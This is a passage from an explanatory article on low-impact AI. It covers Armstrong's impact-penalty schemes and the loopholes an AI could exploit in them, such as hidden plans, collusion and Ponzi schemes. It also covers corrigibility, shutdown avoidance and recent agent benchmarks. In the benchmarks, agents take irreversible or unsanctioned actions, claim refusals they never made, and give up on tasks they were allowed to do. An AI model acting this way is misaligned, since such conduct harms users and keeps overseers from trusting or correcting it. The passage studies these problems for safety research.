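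The exemption leaves the message unrestricted. Armstrong describes the result as an AI with no "back channels" rather than a low-impact AI, and he would limit the output to coordinates so that it can't carry anything else. A commenter on his post doubted that designers could choose the right limit, since a channel that is too narrow can't carry a useful answer and one that is too wide lets the AI pursue its goal through the message. For some requests, such as the design of a safe superintelligence, there may be no safe width. Splitting the request among several AIs might not help, since they could collude to produce the answer that one AI would have given. Armstrong thought the comet was an easier case, in which the channel could be one particular wire, provided that nobody learned anything useful from the AI by another route.

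An AI could hide a plan even in a pair of coordinates, as with the dust cloud that could cover the Earth. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, raised a related problem in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can use a system that only solves mathematical problems. But if the AI has to work out the physics itself, a "correct" coordinate might achieve its result through a mechanism nobody intended. So the output channel is safest when people understand the problem well enough to manage without a superintelligence.

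### Conditioning on success

Armstrong and Levinstein also looked for a way to restrict the message. If the AI doesn't start, a substitute in the box answers instead, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages. A coherent message is then no longer evidence that the AI ran. But unless the message is exempt, the AI's safest course is to imitate the substitute perfectly, which would make it no more useful than the substitute.

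They therefore exempt an announcement of success from the penalty, rather than the message. Suppose the box recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector chooses if the AI is off. If the chosen stock does better than all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. Without the AI, the chance of this announcement is 1 in 1,000. The penalty compares only histories in which the owners make this announcement, so the world in which the AI picked the winner has to resemble one in which a random selector got lucky. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of a result that could have happened anyway.

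An AI whose goal was to bring about the announcement might bribe or hack the people who make it. Here the announcement only determines which world the AI's own world is compared with, and that comparison world has no AI that could cheat. If the AI cheated, its own world would differ more from the comparison world and the penalty would rise.

This works only if success by luck isn't too rare. With the comet, a random pair of coordinates has one chance in a trillion of being right. Suppose the astronomers also had one chance in a million of being wrong about the collision. If the AI was off and people still announced that the comet had missed, an astronomers' mistake would be a million times more likely to be the reason than a lucky shot. The AI's impact would therefore be measured against a world in which the comet was never going to hit, which would give the AI a reason to hide that the laser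 had destroyed anything. The method is much better suited to choosing from a thousand known options than to solving a problem whose answer nobody could guess.

The penalty also applies only if the announcement is made. If the stock does badly, the penalty does not restrain anything the AI has arranged for that outcome, so the designers would need a second penalty to cover it.

### Alice and Bob

Armstrong felt that exempting an output channel was cheating. In *High impact from low impact* (2015), he instead divides the asteroid problem between two AIs, named Alice and Bob in his paper with Levinstein. Alice supplies the laser's x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. The designers penalise each AI only for its impact in worlds where the other is off.

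Suppose each coordinate has a million possible settings. If Bob is off and the y-coordinate is random, the right x-coordinate gives the laser only one chance in a million of hitting the asteroid. Alice can therefore give the correct x-coordinate and still have a low impact by its own measure, and Bob can do the same with the y-coordinate. Because both are actually on, the laser hits. Alice may be almost certain that Bob is on, but its objective excludes worlds where Bob is on. Alice would still be penalized for hiding something dangerous in its coordinate, or for escaping and seizing resources, because either would have a large impact even with Bob off.

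One reader asked why Armstrong needed two coordinates if he could already make an AI act on a false belief. Armstrong answered that "deflect the meteor but without having undue impact on the world" is hard to define. A false belief and a reduced impact are both easier to define, and he hoped that combining them would produce the same result.

A third reader found a more serious problem. If Bob is off, the asteroid almost certainly hits the Earth, and Alice plans as if that will happen. It could run a Ponzi scheme to pay for more computers, taking money only from people who wouldn't withdraw it before the collision. By Alice's measure this does almost no harm, because the asteroid hits before anybody loses their savings. In the real world the asteroid never hits, so the investors lose everything. The same problem affects any task in which failure would be a disaster, and people would most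 want a superintelligence for those tasks.

The scheme also requires Alice and Bob not to find out about each other. If they are robots that can walk around, each will see that the other is on but still have to act as if it were off. *The president didn't die* (2015), another of Armstrong's posts, explores two ways of building such an AI. Its example is an AI that behaves well only if the US president died on a particular 1 April. If the AI has to believe this whatever it sees, it must explain the living president as a conspiracy. Each time it fails to find the conspirators, they seem more powerful to it, until it starts to doubt the laws of physics.

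Dewey suggested letting the AI learn normally and changing that one fact just before each prediction. Armstrong supposes that the vice president would start a nuclear war after taking office, and that the war would destroy Paris. The AI would then walk through an intact Paris as if the city were in ruins. If it saw an army barracks, it would start digging to find out whether any of the building had survived.

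Two AIs can also end up like Alice and Bob by accident. Suppose they share a task, and each will take over all of it if the other stops. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing that each can then count its own impact as almost zero, because the other would have done the work anyway. Together they could rebuild a continent without either incurring a significant penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch and don't prove that it solves the problem.

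### Low impact as a learned concept

If Alice and Bob are to work in the open, they need an idea of low impact that still holds when they meet. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that Alice could learn general rules for worlds in which Bob is off, such as "don't take over the world", and build them into a robot that goes out and aims the laser. But rules that agree in all those worlds can disagree elsewhere. For example, the rule "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on" is harmless whenever Bob is off, so Alice cannot rule it out by learning about those worlds.

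The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same problem with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green when somebody observes it before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". The date in its definition is not enough to rule out "grue", because "green" can be defined with a date too. If "bleen" means blue before the date and green afterwards, somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards, and would find our word just as artificial.

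Armstrong argues in *Green emeralds, grue diamonds* that whether a concept is natural depends on the world its users live in. He imagines a planet where several green suns are always visible and a blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds there look blue when the blue sun is up and green when it isn't, so "grue" is a useful everyday word for what we would call white. On Earth, you need to know the time to tell whether something is "currently grue", but not to tell whether it is green.

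He turned this into a test in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015). Let X now mean that the other AI is on, let Z be a possible concept, and let E be the evidence. The test uses the ratio

P(X and Z|E) × P(not X and not Z|E) / [P(X and not Z|E) × P(not X and Z|E)]

A natural concept is one for which the logarithm of this ratio varies as little as possible with the evidence. If Z is "there is a nuclear war", and war is independent of whether the other AI is on, the ratio is always 1. If Z is instead "there is a war and the other AI is off, or there is peace and it is on", the ratio is ((1 − q)/q)², where q is the probability of war, so it is 1 when q is 50% and 81 when q is 10%. This artificial concept fails the test because its ratio changes with every piece of news about the war.

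An AI could cheat on a test of its impact by changing the evidence the test uses. Armstrong's example is a machine that hides everything in boxes, smashes the clocks and installs "bleen detectors" everywhere, so that bleen becomes easier to observe than blue. He therefore based the test on a theoretical sample of evidence that the AI can't physically affect.

He also required that switching on the other AI change the probability of each concept by no more than a factor of 100. In his example, the laser reduces the chance of a collision only about tenfold, so "the asteroid hits the Earth" passes. "There is another robot over there" becomes vastly more likely when the other AI is on, so it fails, and the robot's goals can't depend on it. But people in the comments recognised that a limit of 100 wasn't safe, because it could let the chance of a nuclear war rise from 0.1% to 10%. One suggestion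 was to reduce the limit to 2 and make an exception for an announcement that the asteroid had missed. Armstrong wrote in the post that he wasn't sure the idea was sound.

Stuart Armstrong was still working on the general problem in 2022, under the name "concept extrapolation". The podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) gives the example of extending the idea of mass after learning that the world obeys special relativity.

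### Which consequences should the AI allow?

These methods all work only if the designers can separate the effects they want from the ones they don't. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that paints cars pink shows how difficult this is. The owners are supposed to see the new colour, so the AI shouldn't count their surprise as an impact it has to prevent.

If the designers exempted everything that follows from the cars being pink, the exemption would also cover an AI that painted them with pink nanomachines that copy themselves and eat the bystanders. The obvious difference is that people would object to being eaten but not to being surprised by pink cars. As Yudkowsky points out, an AI that can make this distinction has to know which effects are bad, and limiting its impact was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

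He considers a rule that doesn't depend on values, under which the AI could allow only the typical consequences of a task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice the colour, and very few lead to self-copying machines, so the rule would allow the first and forbid the second. But if most ways of shutting down a nuclear power station release a little radioactivity, the rule would allow the typical release, when people would want the AI to prevent any release. "Most ways" also has no clear meaning until somebody decides how to count the ways.

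The designers therefore seem to need some judgement about human values, though perhaps only a little. Yudkowsky suggests that a task may have only a few large side effects that people want to allow. For a cancer cure, the designers could permit patients to feel healthier and the population to grow and use more resources, then tell the AI to minimise all other effects. They would need to judge a short list of effects rather than describe everything that people care about. This seems workable for cancer, where people can write most of the list in advance, but it is much less promising for a technology that nobody has thought of yet.

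Yudkowsky's fallback is to have operators review a ranked list of the plan's effects. For the pink cars, they might see "owners notice the colour" and "the paint makes copies of itself" near the top. The operators would use their own values to approve the first and reject the second.

Because it requires approval, this fallback also gives the AI a reason to prefer plans whose bad effects people will approve by mistake, or to influence what its operators think. The designers would have to remove that incentive separately. The operators also have to understand what they read. An entry such as "changes to soil bacteria in 40 countries" might be trivial or might mean the end of agriculture, and the operators could need the AI's help to tell which.

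Arbital describes a further safeguard called an abortable plan. If the AI used self-copying machines to paint a car, it would give every machine and copy a quiet self-destruct command. Operators who had approved the wrong plan could then stop it halfway with little lasting effect. This would protect them only against harm they noticed in time.

### Two strawberries

Yudkowsky's task of putting two identical strawberries on a plate and doing nothing else combines all of these requirements. The strawberries must match cell by cell but need not match molecule by molecule. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), explains what each part tests. Nobody can copy a strawberry cell by cell today, so an AI that does it must be very capable. If it copies a strawberry rather than doing something else, its designers have managed to direct it. If it then does nothing else, it is either corrigible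 or very well aligned with what people mean by inaction.

The methods in this section don't fit the task well. The plate could serve as an output channel, but a strawberry holds far more information than a pair of coordinates, and nobody could check every cell for something harmful. Conditioning on success fails because the chance of two such strawberries appearing by luck is practically zero. The work is also hard to divide between Alice and Bob. Human review is more promising, since operators could supply the materials in a closed room and reject any plan that reached outside it. They would still have to know what the AI's new technology could do.

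"Do nothing else" is also a strange thing to ask of an AI with good values. It would know that it could save people who were dying, and would have a reason to help them once it finished the strawberries. An AI with bad values would also have reasons to carry on. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't pursue the goal while it is off. The strawberry AI might want to stay on to check the strawberries again or to guard the plate.

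Soares doubts that ordinary training can remove this tendency. He imagines a company that trains an AI not to strip-mine the landscape in the video game Minecraft and to leave a game when certain characters tell it to. The AI passes every test, but he predicts that once it can master fields such as physics and bioengineering, its skills will carry over to the real world without its restraint. He argues that many kinds of training lead an AI towards the same accurate ways of thinking, while nothing comparable leads it towards the goals its designers wanted.

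The prediction is hard to test in advance, and Soares admits that people who doubt it now may keep doubting it until it is too late. One researcher who replied to him accepted that there was a problem, but thought corrigibility was too poorly defined to combine with a narrow task such as the strawberries. She proposed that the AI learn its user's preferences directly instead. That would give up the main attraction of low impact, which was to make a powerful machine safe before anybody had taught it what people want.

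## How well do today's AI agents avoid irreversible changes?

To keep today's AI agents from making irreversible changes, developers mostly rely on written instructions and checks around the agents' tools rather than training with a formal impact penalty. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how each company's models should behave, tell the models to stay within the scope of a task and to prefer actions that people can undo.

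Developers also write rules for particular jobs. The simulated office assistant in *Small agents should know what their tools do* has five: ask before doing anything irreversible, never repeat an action that creates, sends or pays, read current data before changing it, ask when information is missing, and use no tools when the request doesn't need them. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had these rules in its instructions but still deleted or sent something without asking 94 times in 498 tasks. It asked before about two thirds of the deletions but rarely before sending. In 10% of tasks it changed something unrelated to the request.

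Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, blame the way developers train and test agents. Training rewards confident, finished answers because human raters tend to prefer them. Benchmarks measure how many tasks an agent completes. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked, while an agent that spends too many turns checking may reach the step limit and score nothing. They cite a finding that graders of web agents gave a zero both to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a user's credit card details.

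### Sorting actions by reversibility

A check on a tool has to know what the tool does. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. These marks don't explain how to undo a call, who may undo it or how long they have. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes that do more of this work:

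| Class | What it takes to recover | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing | reading a database | act |
| R1, restorable | the agent puts back the exact earlier state | saving a new version of some code | act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | a further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | creating a database table | ask, or spend from an approved budget |
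| R3, hard to recover | a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | closing a browser tab | ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | nothing will do it | sending a message to outsiders | never act alone |

An action counts as R1 only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has permission to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The classifier assigns R4 to any call it doesn't recognise.

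Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 real tools. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. These labels are drafts. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 completed ratings, only 75 matched the original label, and 67 were stricter. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

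Relative reachability and AUP calculate what an agent could no longer reach or achieve after an action. Here, a person labels each tool in advance, so the label's accuracy depends on how well that person predicts how others will use the tool.

### What a label can miss

Suppose an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person and then deletes the message. The mailbox looks much as it did before, but the recipient has read the list. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class deliberate delivery to outsiders as R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy. *Small agents should know what their tools do* also counts sending an email as irreversible, for the same reason.

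Less obvious disclosures are harder to classify. When a notification is only a side effect of a change, Waghmare and Sufi classify the change by whether the agent can reverse it. Moving a meeting could therefore count as restorable even if the guests have already changed their train tickets.

Two actions that look harmless on their own can also leak data when combined. An agent might read a private file and then open a web page whose address contains what it read. Waghmare and Sufi's software can track a whole session. Once the agent has read data, the software treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

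One test replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained attacks, to see when the session check would have asked for approval. Twenty-nine of the successful attacks could be tied to a particular action. The session check would have asked for approval at all 29, compared with 18 for a simple rule that asks before every write. All 11 extra cases depend on treating a web visit as a possible leak. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the session check would have made 1,904 requests for approval, only nine more than the simple rule. But only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. Because the runs were recorded, the test also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

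Undoing an action can cause damage too. In another experiment, an agent edited a file, and then a person edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the person's work in all four test files. A procedure that removed only the agent's edit kept that work, and when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A test that compared the file with its state when the agent started would score restoring the saved copy as a perfect recovery, even though this erased an edit the person would have made if the agent had never run.

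Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. If a colleague saved a version after the agent did, the command to go back one version removed the colleague's version and kept the agent's.

Closing a tab can be reversible in one browser but not in another, so a single label for the action will be wrong in some cases. When experimenters reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox recovered the unsaved contents of a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a more elaborate editor.

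### Knowing when not to act

Even with accurate labels, an agent has to notice when it shouldn't carry out a request. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing name, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. The agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

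The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. The models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but stopped on only 59.1% of those they should have declined. They did best when they lacked a suitable tool and worst when the evidence conflicted. On tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool result had revealed it.

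The models were no more careful when a task would have changed the environment. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and on 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information. In one test, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

In 59.9% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it stopped and said that it was doing so. In another 17.8% it took no critical action but never said it was holding back, and in 19.7% it went ahead without refusing. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent acted and then claimed to have refused. GPT-5.1 did this in about a tenth of its runs on tasks that would have changed the environment.

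Some of these cases may be confusion rather than deceit. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An agent that then declines to rebook may report only that decision and omit the cancellation. Even if the omission is a mistake, the traveller has no flight, and an overseer who reads only the last message would think the agent had not acted. Liu and colleagues identified the 115 runs by comparing the agents' messages with their tool-call records. Their scoring still passed 17 of these runs because it used only the agent's message to judge tasks that asked for information.

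### The price of caution

The simplest way to make an agent stop is to instruct it to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models in 144 scenarios from ToolEmu. In this benchmark, one language model imitates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The requests are mostly harmless but leave out something important. For instance, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery without saying which Alice Smith.

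Telling the agents they could quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 while its helpfulness score fell only from 1.05 to 1.03. Some models hardly responded to the instruction, and Llama 3.1 8B never quit.

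An agent could abandon nearly three quarters of its tasks and remain almost as helpful, partly because the agents weren't very helpful to begin with. The scoring may also have contributed. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that ToolEmu's original instructions for judging helpfulness overlapped heavily with safety. Bonagiri and colleagues used ToolEmu's evaluation method, so an agent may have earned some of its helpfulness points by stopping safely. Even so, GPT-4o's helpfulness score fell from 1.16 to 0.85.

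Plaut, who had also worked on the quitting study, removed the references to safety from the helpfulness instructions. He then trained four open models on pairs of recorded attempts at the same task, teaching them to prefer the better one. Training for safety made the models much safer, and they kept 84% of that gain after a second round of training for helpfulness. This is encouraging for developers who fear that later training will remove an agent's restraint.

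But the safer models were less helpful. Across all of Plaut's training runs, differences in safety scores accounted for 77% of the variation in helpfulness scores. The trade-off remained when models were trained on both scores together, although the training data contained attempts that did well on both. A good strategy was often as simple as gathering information with the tools and then offering the user clear options. Refusing isn't always safe, either. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a fire engine to a burning building, and refusing could be among the most dangerous responses.

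A gate outside the model has a similar drawback. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for a way to undo each proposed change before allowing it. The gate uses a handwritten list of which actions reverse which, and scores each undo step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal can score 1, one that leaves a cancellation fee scores less, and an action that can't be undone scores 0. The whole sequence gets its lowest step's score, so one irreversible step brings it to 0 even if the other steps are perfectly reversible. The gate blocks anything that scores below 0.8.

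Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Task completion scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B's score on shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. In the shop, the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges, which the customers may have wanted.

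Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. One version of the gate recognised no way to undo changes in the airline domain, so it blocked nearly all of them. It still gained 0.087 with one model, about as much as the full version's 0.080 in the same set of experiments. Agents can do surprisingly well on such tests by refusing to act. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that an agent giving only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, the forerunner of the benchmark Kang and colleagues used. The scores also measure task completion rather than harm avoided, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless.

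Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that when an agent's action is blocked, its next step should depend on the reason. If the request lacks a detail, the agent asks for it. If the agent can't tell whether an earlier step worked, it makes one limited check and hands over to a person if the check fails. If a step would create a commitment that the user hasn't approved, the agent explains the consequences and asks for approval. In a preliminary test with seven model families and 144 scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves, this approach blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and kept 75–92% of authorised scenarios usable.

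Developers can also accidentally teach an agent to refuse. Public collections of training examples contain stock refusals, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* shows that training on these made a small model stop using its tools. Its accuracy on one part of a standard test fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, then recovered to 84.8% after the researchers filtered out the refusals.

### Resisting a false complaint

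Sometimes a user or colleague pressures an agent to make a harmful change. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 365 tasks in which the agent inherited or produced correct work and then received a false complaint that the work had caused a later problem. The agent had good evidence for leaving the work alone but couldn't be sure with the information it had, so it should have kept the work and asked for more.

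In one task, a manager blames a website's approved security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol removed the certificate even though it had acknowledged that no replacement existed and that removal would shut off the site's secure connection.

The 14 models' rates of damaging correct work ranged from 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax-M2.7. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make the change. Claude Opus 5 did damage in 19.7% of runs, and in 59% of those damaging runs it had first cited the evidence that supported the existing work. The rate also varied with the software used to let a model work on a computer: Grok-4.5 did damage in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode. A safety score for the model alone could therefore mislead whoever deploys it.

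Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies on GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, which together had done damage in 41.9% of runs:

- A written rule told the agent to present new evidence that it could check before it deleted or reversed verified work. Damage fell to 13.2% of runs.
- A gate held back irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Damage fell to 11.9%, a cut of about 72%.
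- A version of the gate that became active only when the agent seemed to be accepting false blame or ignoring evidence reduced damage to 10.8%, a cut of about 74%.

The written rule did nearly as well as the gates, which suggests that a precise instruction at the right moment can work much better than a general request to be careful. But every complaint in the test was false, so an agent that ignored them all would have scored perfectly on damage. Mao and colleagues did not measure how often their remedies would stop an agent from fixing a real fault.

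### The gap between judgement and action

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied why an agent might recognise a danger and go ahead anyway, as GPT-5.6-Sol did when it removed the certificate. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, they examined the internals of three open models with between 24 and 32 billion parameters. Each scenario included an action that was possible but broke a stated policy. The researchers presented the same scenario in two ways, asking the model either to judge whether the action should go ahead, by answering "allow" or "block", or to choose its next action from a list. All three models sometimes answered "block" but still preferred the prohibited action when choosing from the list.

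One possible explanation is that the model stops representing the danger when it moves from judging to acting. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a simple detector to predict safety from a model's internal activity while it was judging, then applied the detector to the activity while the model was choosing. The detector's best scores for ranking cases by safety were 0.875, 0.840 and 0.756 in the three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the safety information was therefore still present while the models were choosing.

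They then altered the internal activity directly. A change that pushed the judgement firmly towards "block" had only 1–4% as much effect on the choice of action as a change designed to influence the action itself. The figure stayed below 11% across a range of strengths. The same held when the choice followed the judgement in a single text and the experimenters kept the written verdict fixed at "block".

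This is a worrying result for developers who hope to make agents safer by teaching them to criticise their own plans. It is limited, though, because the experimenters changed the model's internal activity at only one point in the text, and they measured which action the model rated as more likely rather than letting it use real tools. In one model, Mistral, the choice did shift strongly when the written verdict switched between "allow" and "block". The written verdict may therefore restrain an action even where the model's hidden judgement does not. A gate outside the model avoids the problem, since it can enforce a verdict whichever action the model rates as more likely.

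### Would a more capable agent do better?

AI agents have not reliably become more restrained as they have become more capable. Within each model that Liu and colleagues tested, success on one half of a task pair barely predicted success on the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. Newer Claude models were better at stopping than older ones by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting but worse at stopping. This suggests that developers can improve restraint, but not simply by making a model more capable.

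Restraint may also fail to carry over to new situations. After extra training with office tools, Qwen3-4B completed more than 99% of similar tasks without breaking a safety rule. In an online shop with tools it had never seen, it stayed efficient but lost much of its habit of asking first, because it had learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before doing anything irreversible. Adding a description of each tool's effects helped only a little. This resembles Soares's prediction that an AI's skills will carry over to the real world without its restraint, though a failure in such a small model is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

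Much stronger agents still sometimes act outside their instructions. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. Unsanctioned actions aren't always irreversible, but an agent that ignores the limits of its task can't be relied on to follow a rule limiting irreversible changes.

The tests can't show how a far more capable system would behave if it were trying to get past the checks. Most of the failures here seem to come from haste or a wish to please, and the researchers knew in advance which actions would do damage. A superintelligence could find effects nobody had listed, or build tools that no registry covered. Waghmare and Sufi's rule would put every unrecognised call in R4 and send it to a person for approval, which is cautious but would leave people to judge the actions they understood least.

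## Could competing developers be held to the same limits?

A limit that works for one AI may fail when several are running. The baseline for measuring one AI's impact excludes that AI's actions but includes all the other AIs.

Two AIs that back each other up can both count as harmless if each measures its impact by comparing the world with and without its own actions. If they are digging a canal and either would finish it alone, each finds a canal in both worlds, so neither counts the canal as its own impact.

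A single AI could get the same result by building its own backup. Arbital describes an AI that, during its first task, builds a second machine to take over if it ever stops. This hardly counts as an impact, because the pair do only what the first AI would have done alone. By the second task, the backup is part of the baseline, so neither machine seems to make any difference. The designers could make the AI count a backup's effect on later tasks, but an AI that minimises its impact across tasks has other bad incentives. It might install a weather-control system so that its later actions disturb the weather less, or influence its programmers to give it tasks with smaller effects.

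Small impacts also add up. In the example of the examiner with a million yes/no readings, where the penalty was 1/ρ, an AI that raised the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 60% got a penalty of 16,949. If ten AIs each added one percentage point, each would get a penalty of 174, for a total of about 1,740. A developer could therefore avoid about nine tenths of the penalty by dividing the work among ten AIs.

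If each AI were indifferent to the others, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, the canal-digging AIs would have to compare the world with the canal to a world without it, and the full penalty would apply again.

Having each AI ignore the others prevents them from relying on each other, but it doesn't stop their effects from accidentally adding up and might even make this worse. Suppose a hundred AIs may each take 1% of a river for irrigation. An AI that takes account of the others would notice when it was about to use the last of the water. An AI that ignores them would assume the river was full, take its 1% and help to run it dry. Armstrong and Levinstein regard the remedy as only a patch, and warn that people stop patching an idea "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may be long before it is safe.

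Developers sometimes reason that if rivals will build a dangerous technology anyway, their own decision to build it changes very little. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that not building AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Each company may be right that its own decision changes little, but together the companies still produce the technology.

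### Who would stop an unrestricted AI?

Suppose a careful developer builds a superintelligence that keeps to a strict impact limit, and a year later a rival builds one that doesn't. The first AI would not stop the second, because stopping it would be an enormous side effect. If the baseline is the world in which the first AI never ran, it includes a takeover by the rival's AI. The first AI would then have a reason to undo anything it had done to prevent the takeover, just as the robot had a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

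An expected takeover could also weaken the penalty beforehand. If the rival is going to strip the planet in ten years, many of the traces an examiner would look for after 50 years will disappear whatever the first AI does. The first AI could therefore cause a lot of damage in those ten years and be penalised for little of it.

Some alignment researchers conclude that whoever first builds a controllable superintelligence must use it for one large protective action, which they call a pivotal act. The AI might, for example, disable every computer that could train an unrestricted rival. Their premises are that a single unrestricted superintelligence could be catastrophic, that somebody will eventually build one unless something stops them, and that only another superintelligence could stop them in time.

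An impact penalty conflicts with such an act. As Arbital points out, preventing a rogue AI from spreading through space would change the fate of many galaxies. The designers wouldn't want their AI to count this as damage, choose the version of the plan least likely to work, or restore the original odds of catastrophe. They would have to exempt the act from the penalty, so the penalty would restrain everything the AI did except its most consequential action. A mistake in that action could be as bad as the disaster it was meant to prevent.

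The usual reply is that states and companies could do this by agreement. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks on this scale. It recommends a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards. The process would draw on arms control's decades of experience in checking compliance between states that don't trust each other. A body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

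An agreement does not require anyone to trust a superintelligence to carry it out. It also leaves the decision to governments, whereas a pivotal act would let one development team decide for everyone. But an agreement has to come into force before anybody builds the dangerous system, and it has to keep working as the technology becomes cheaper. Which option seems more realistic depends mostly on how long that will take and on whether the parties can check each other's compliance.

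### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what happens without an agreement. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. The model has five quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum M.
- **M** shows how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If M is small, a team can easily overtake a better one by cutting corners. (Armstrong and colleagues write it as µ, but it has nothing to do with the μ in U = u − μR.)
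- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- **e** is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A strict impact penalty counts as part of s if it makes an AI slower to build or less useful.

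Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1 and 0.9, e is 1, and each knows the other's capability. If both choose complete safety, the stronger team wins by 0.1. The weaker team can take the lead by cutting its safety to 0.85. The stronger team regains it by cutting its own to 0.9, the weaker team drops to 0.75, and so on. They stop only when the stronger team's safety has fallen to 0.1, because the weaker team would then need a safety level below zero to win. The stronger team still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 90%.

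In general, if Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, its safety in this scenario is

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. The leader can afford complete safety only if its advantage is at least as large as the enmity. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

Now suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/M. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, because it turns a success worth 1 − e into one worth 1, and success has probability s. But the team has also made a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

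s = M/(en)

again up to a maximum of 1. Five bitter rivals with M at 2 would therefore choose a safety level of 0.4 and have a 60% chance of disaster. If mergers reduced the five teams to two, they would choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With M at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
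|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
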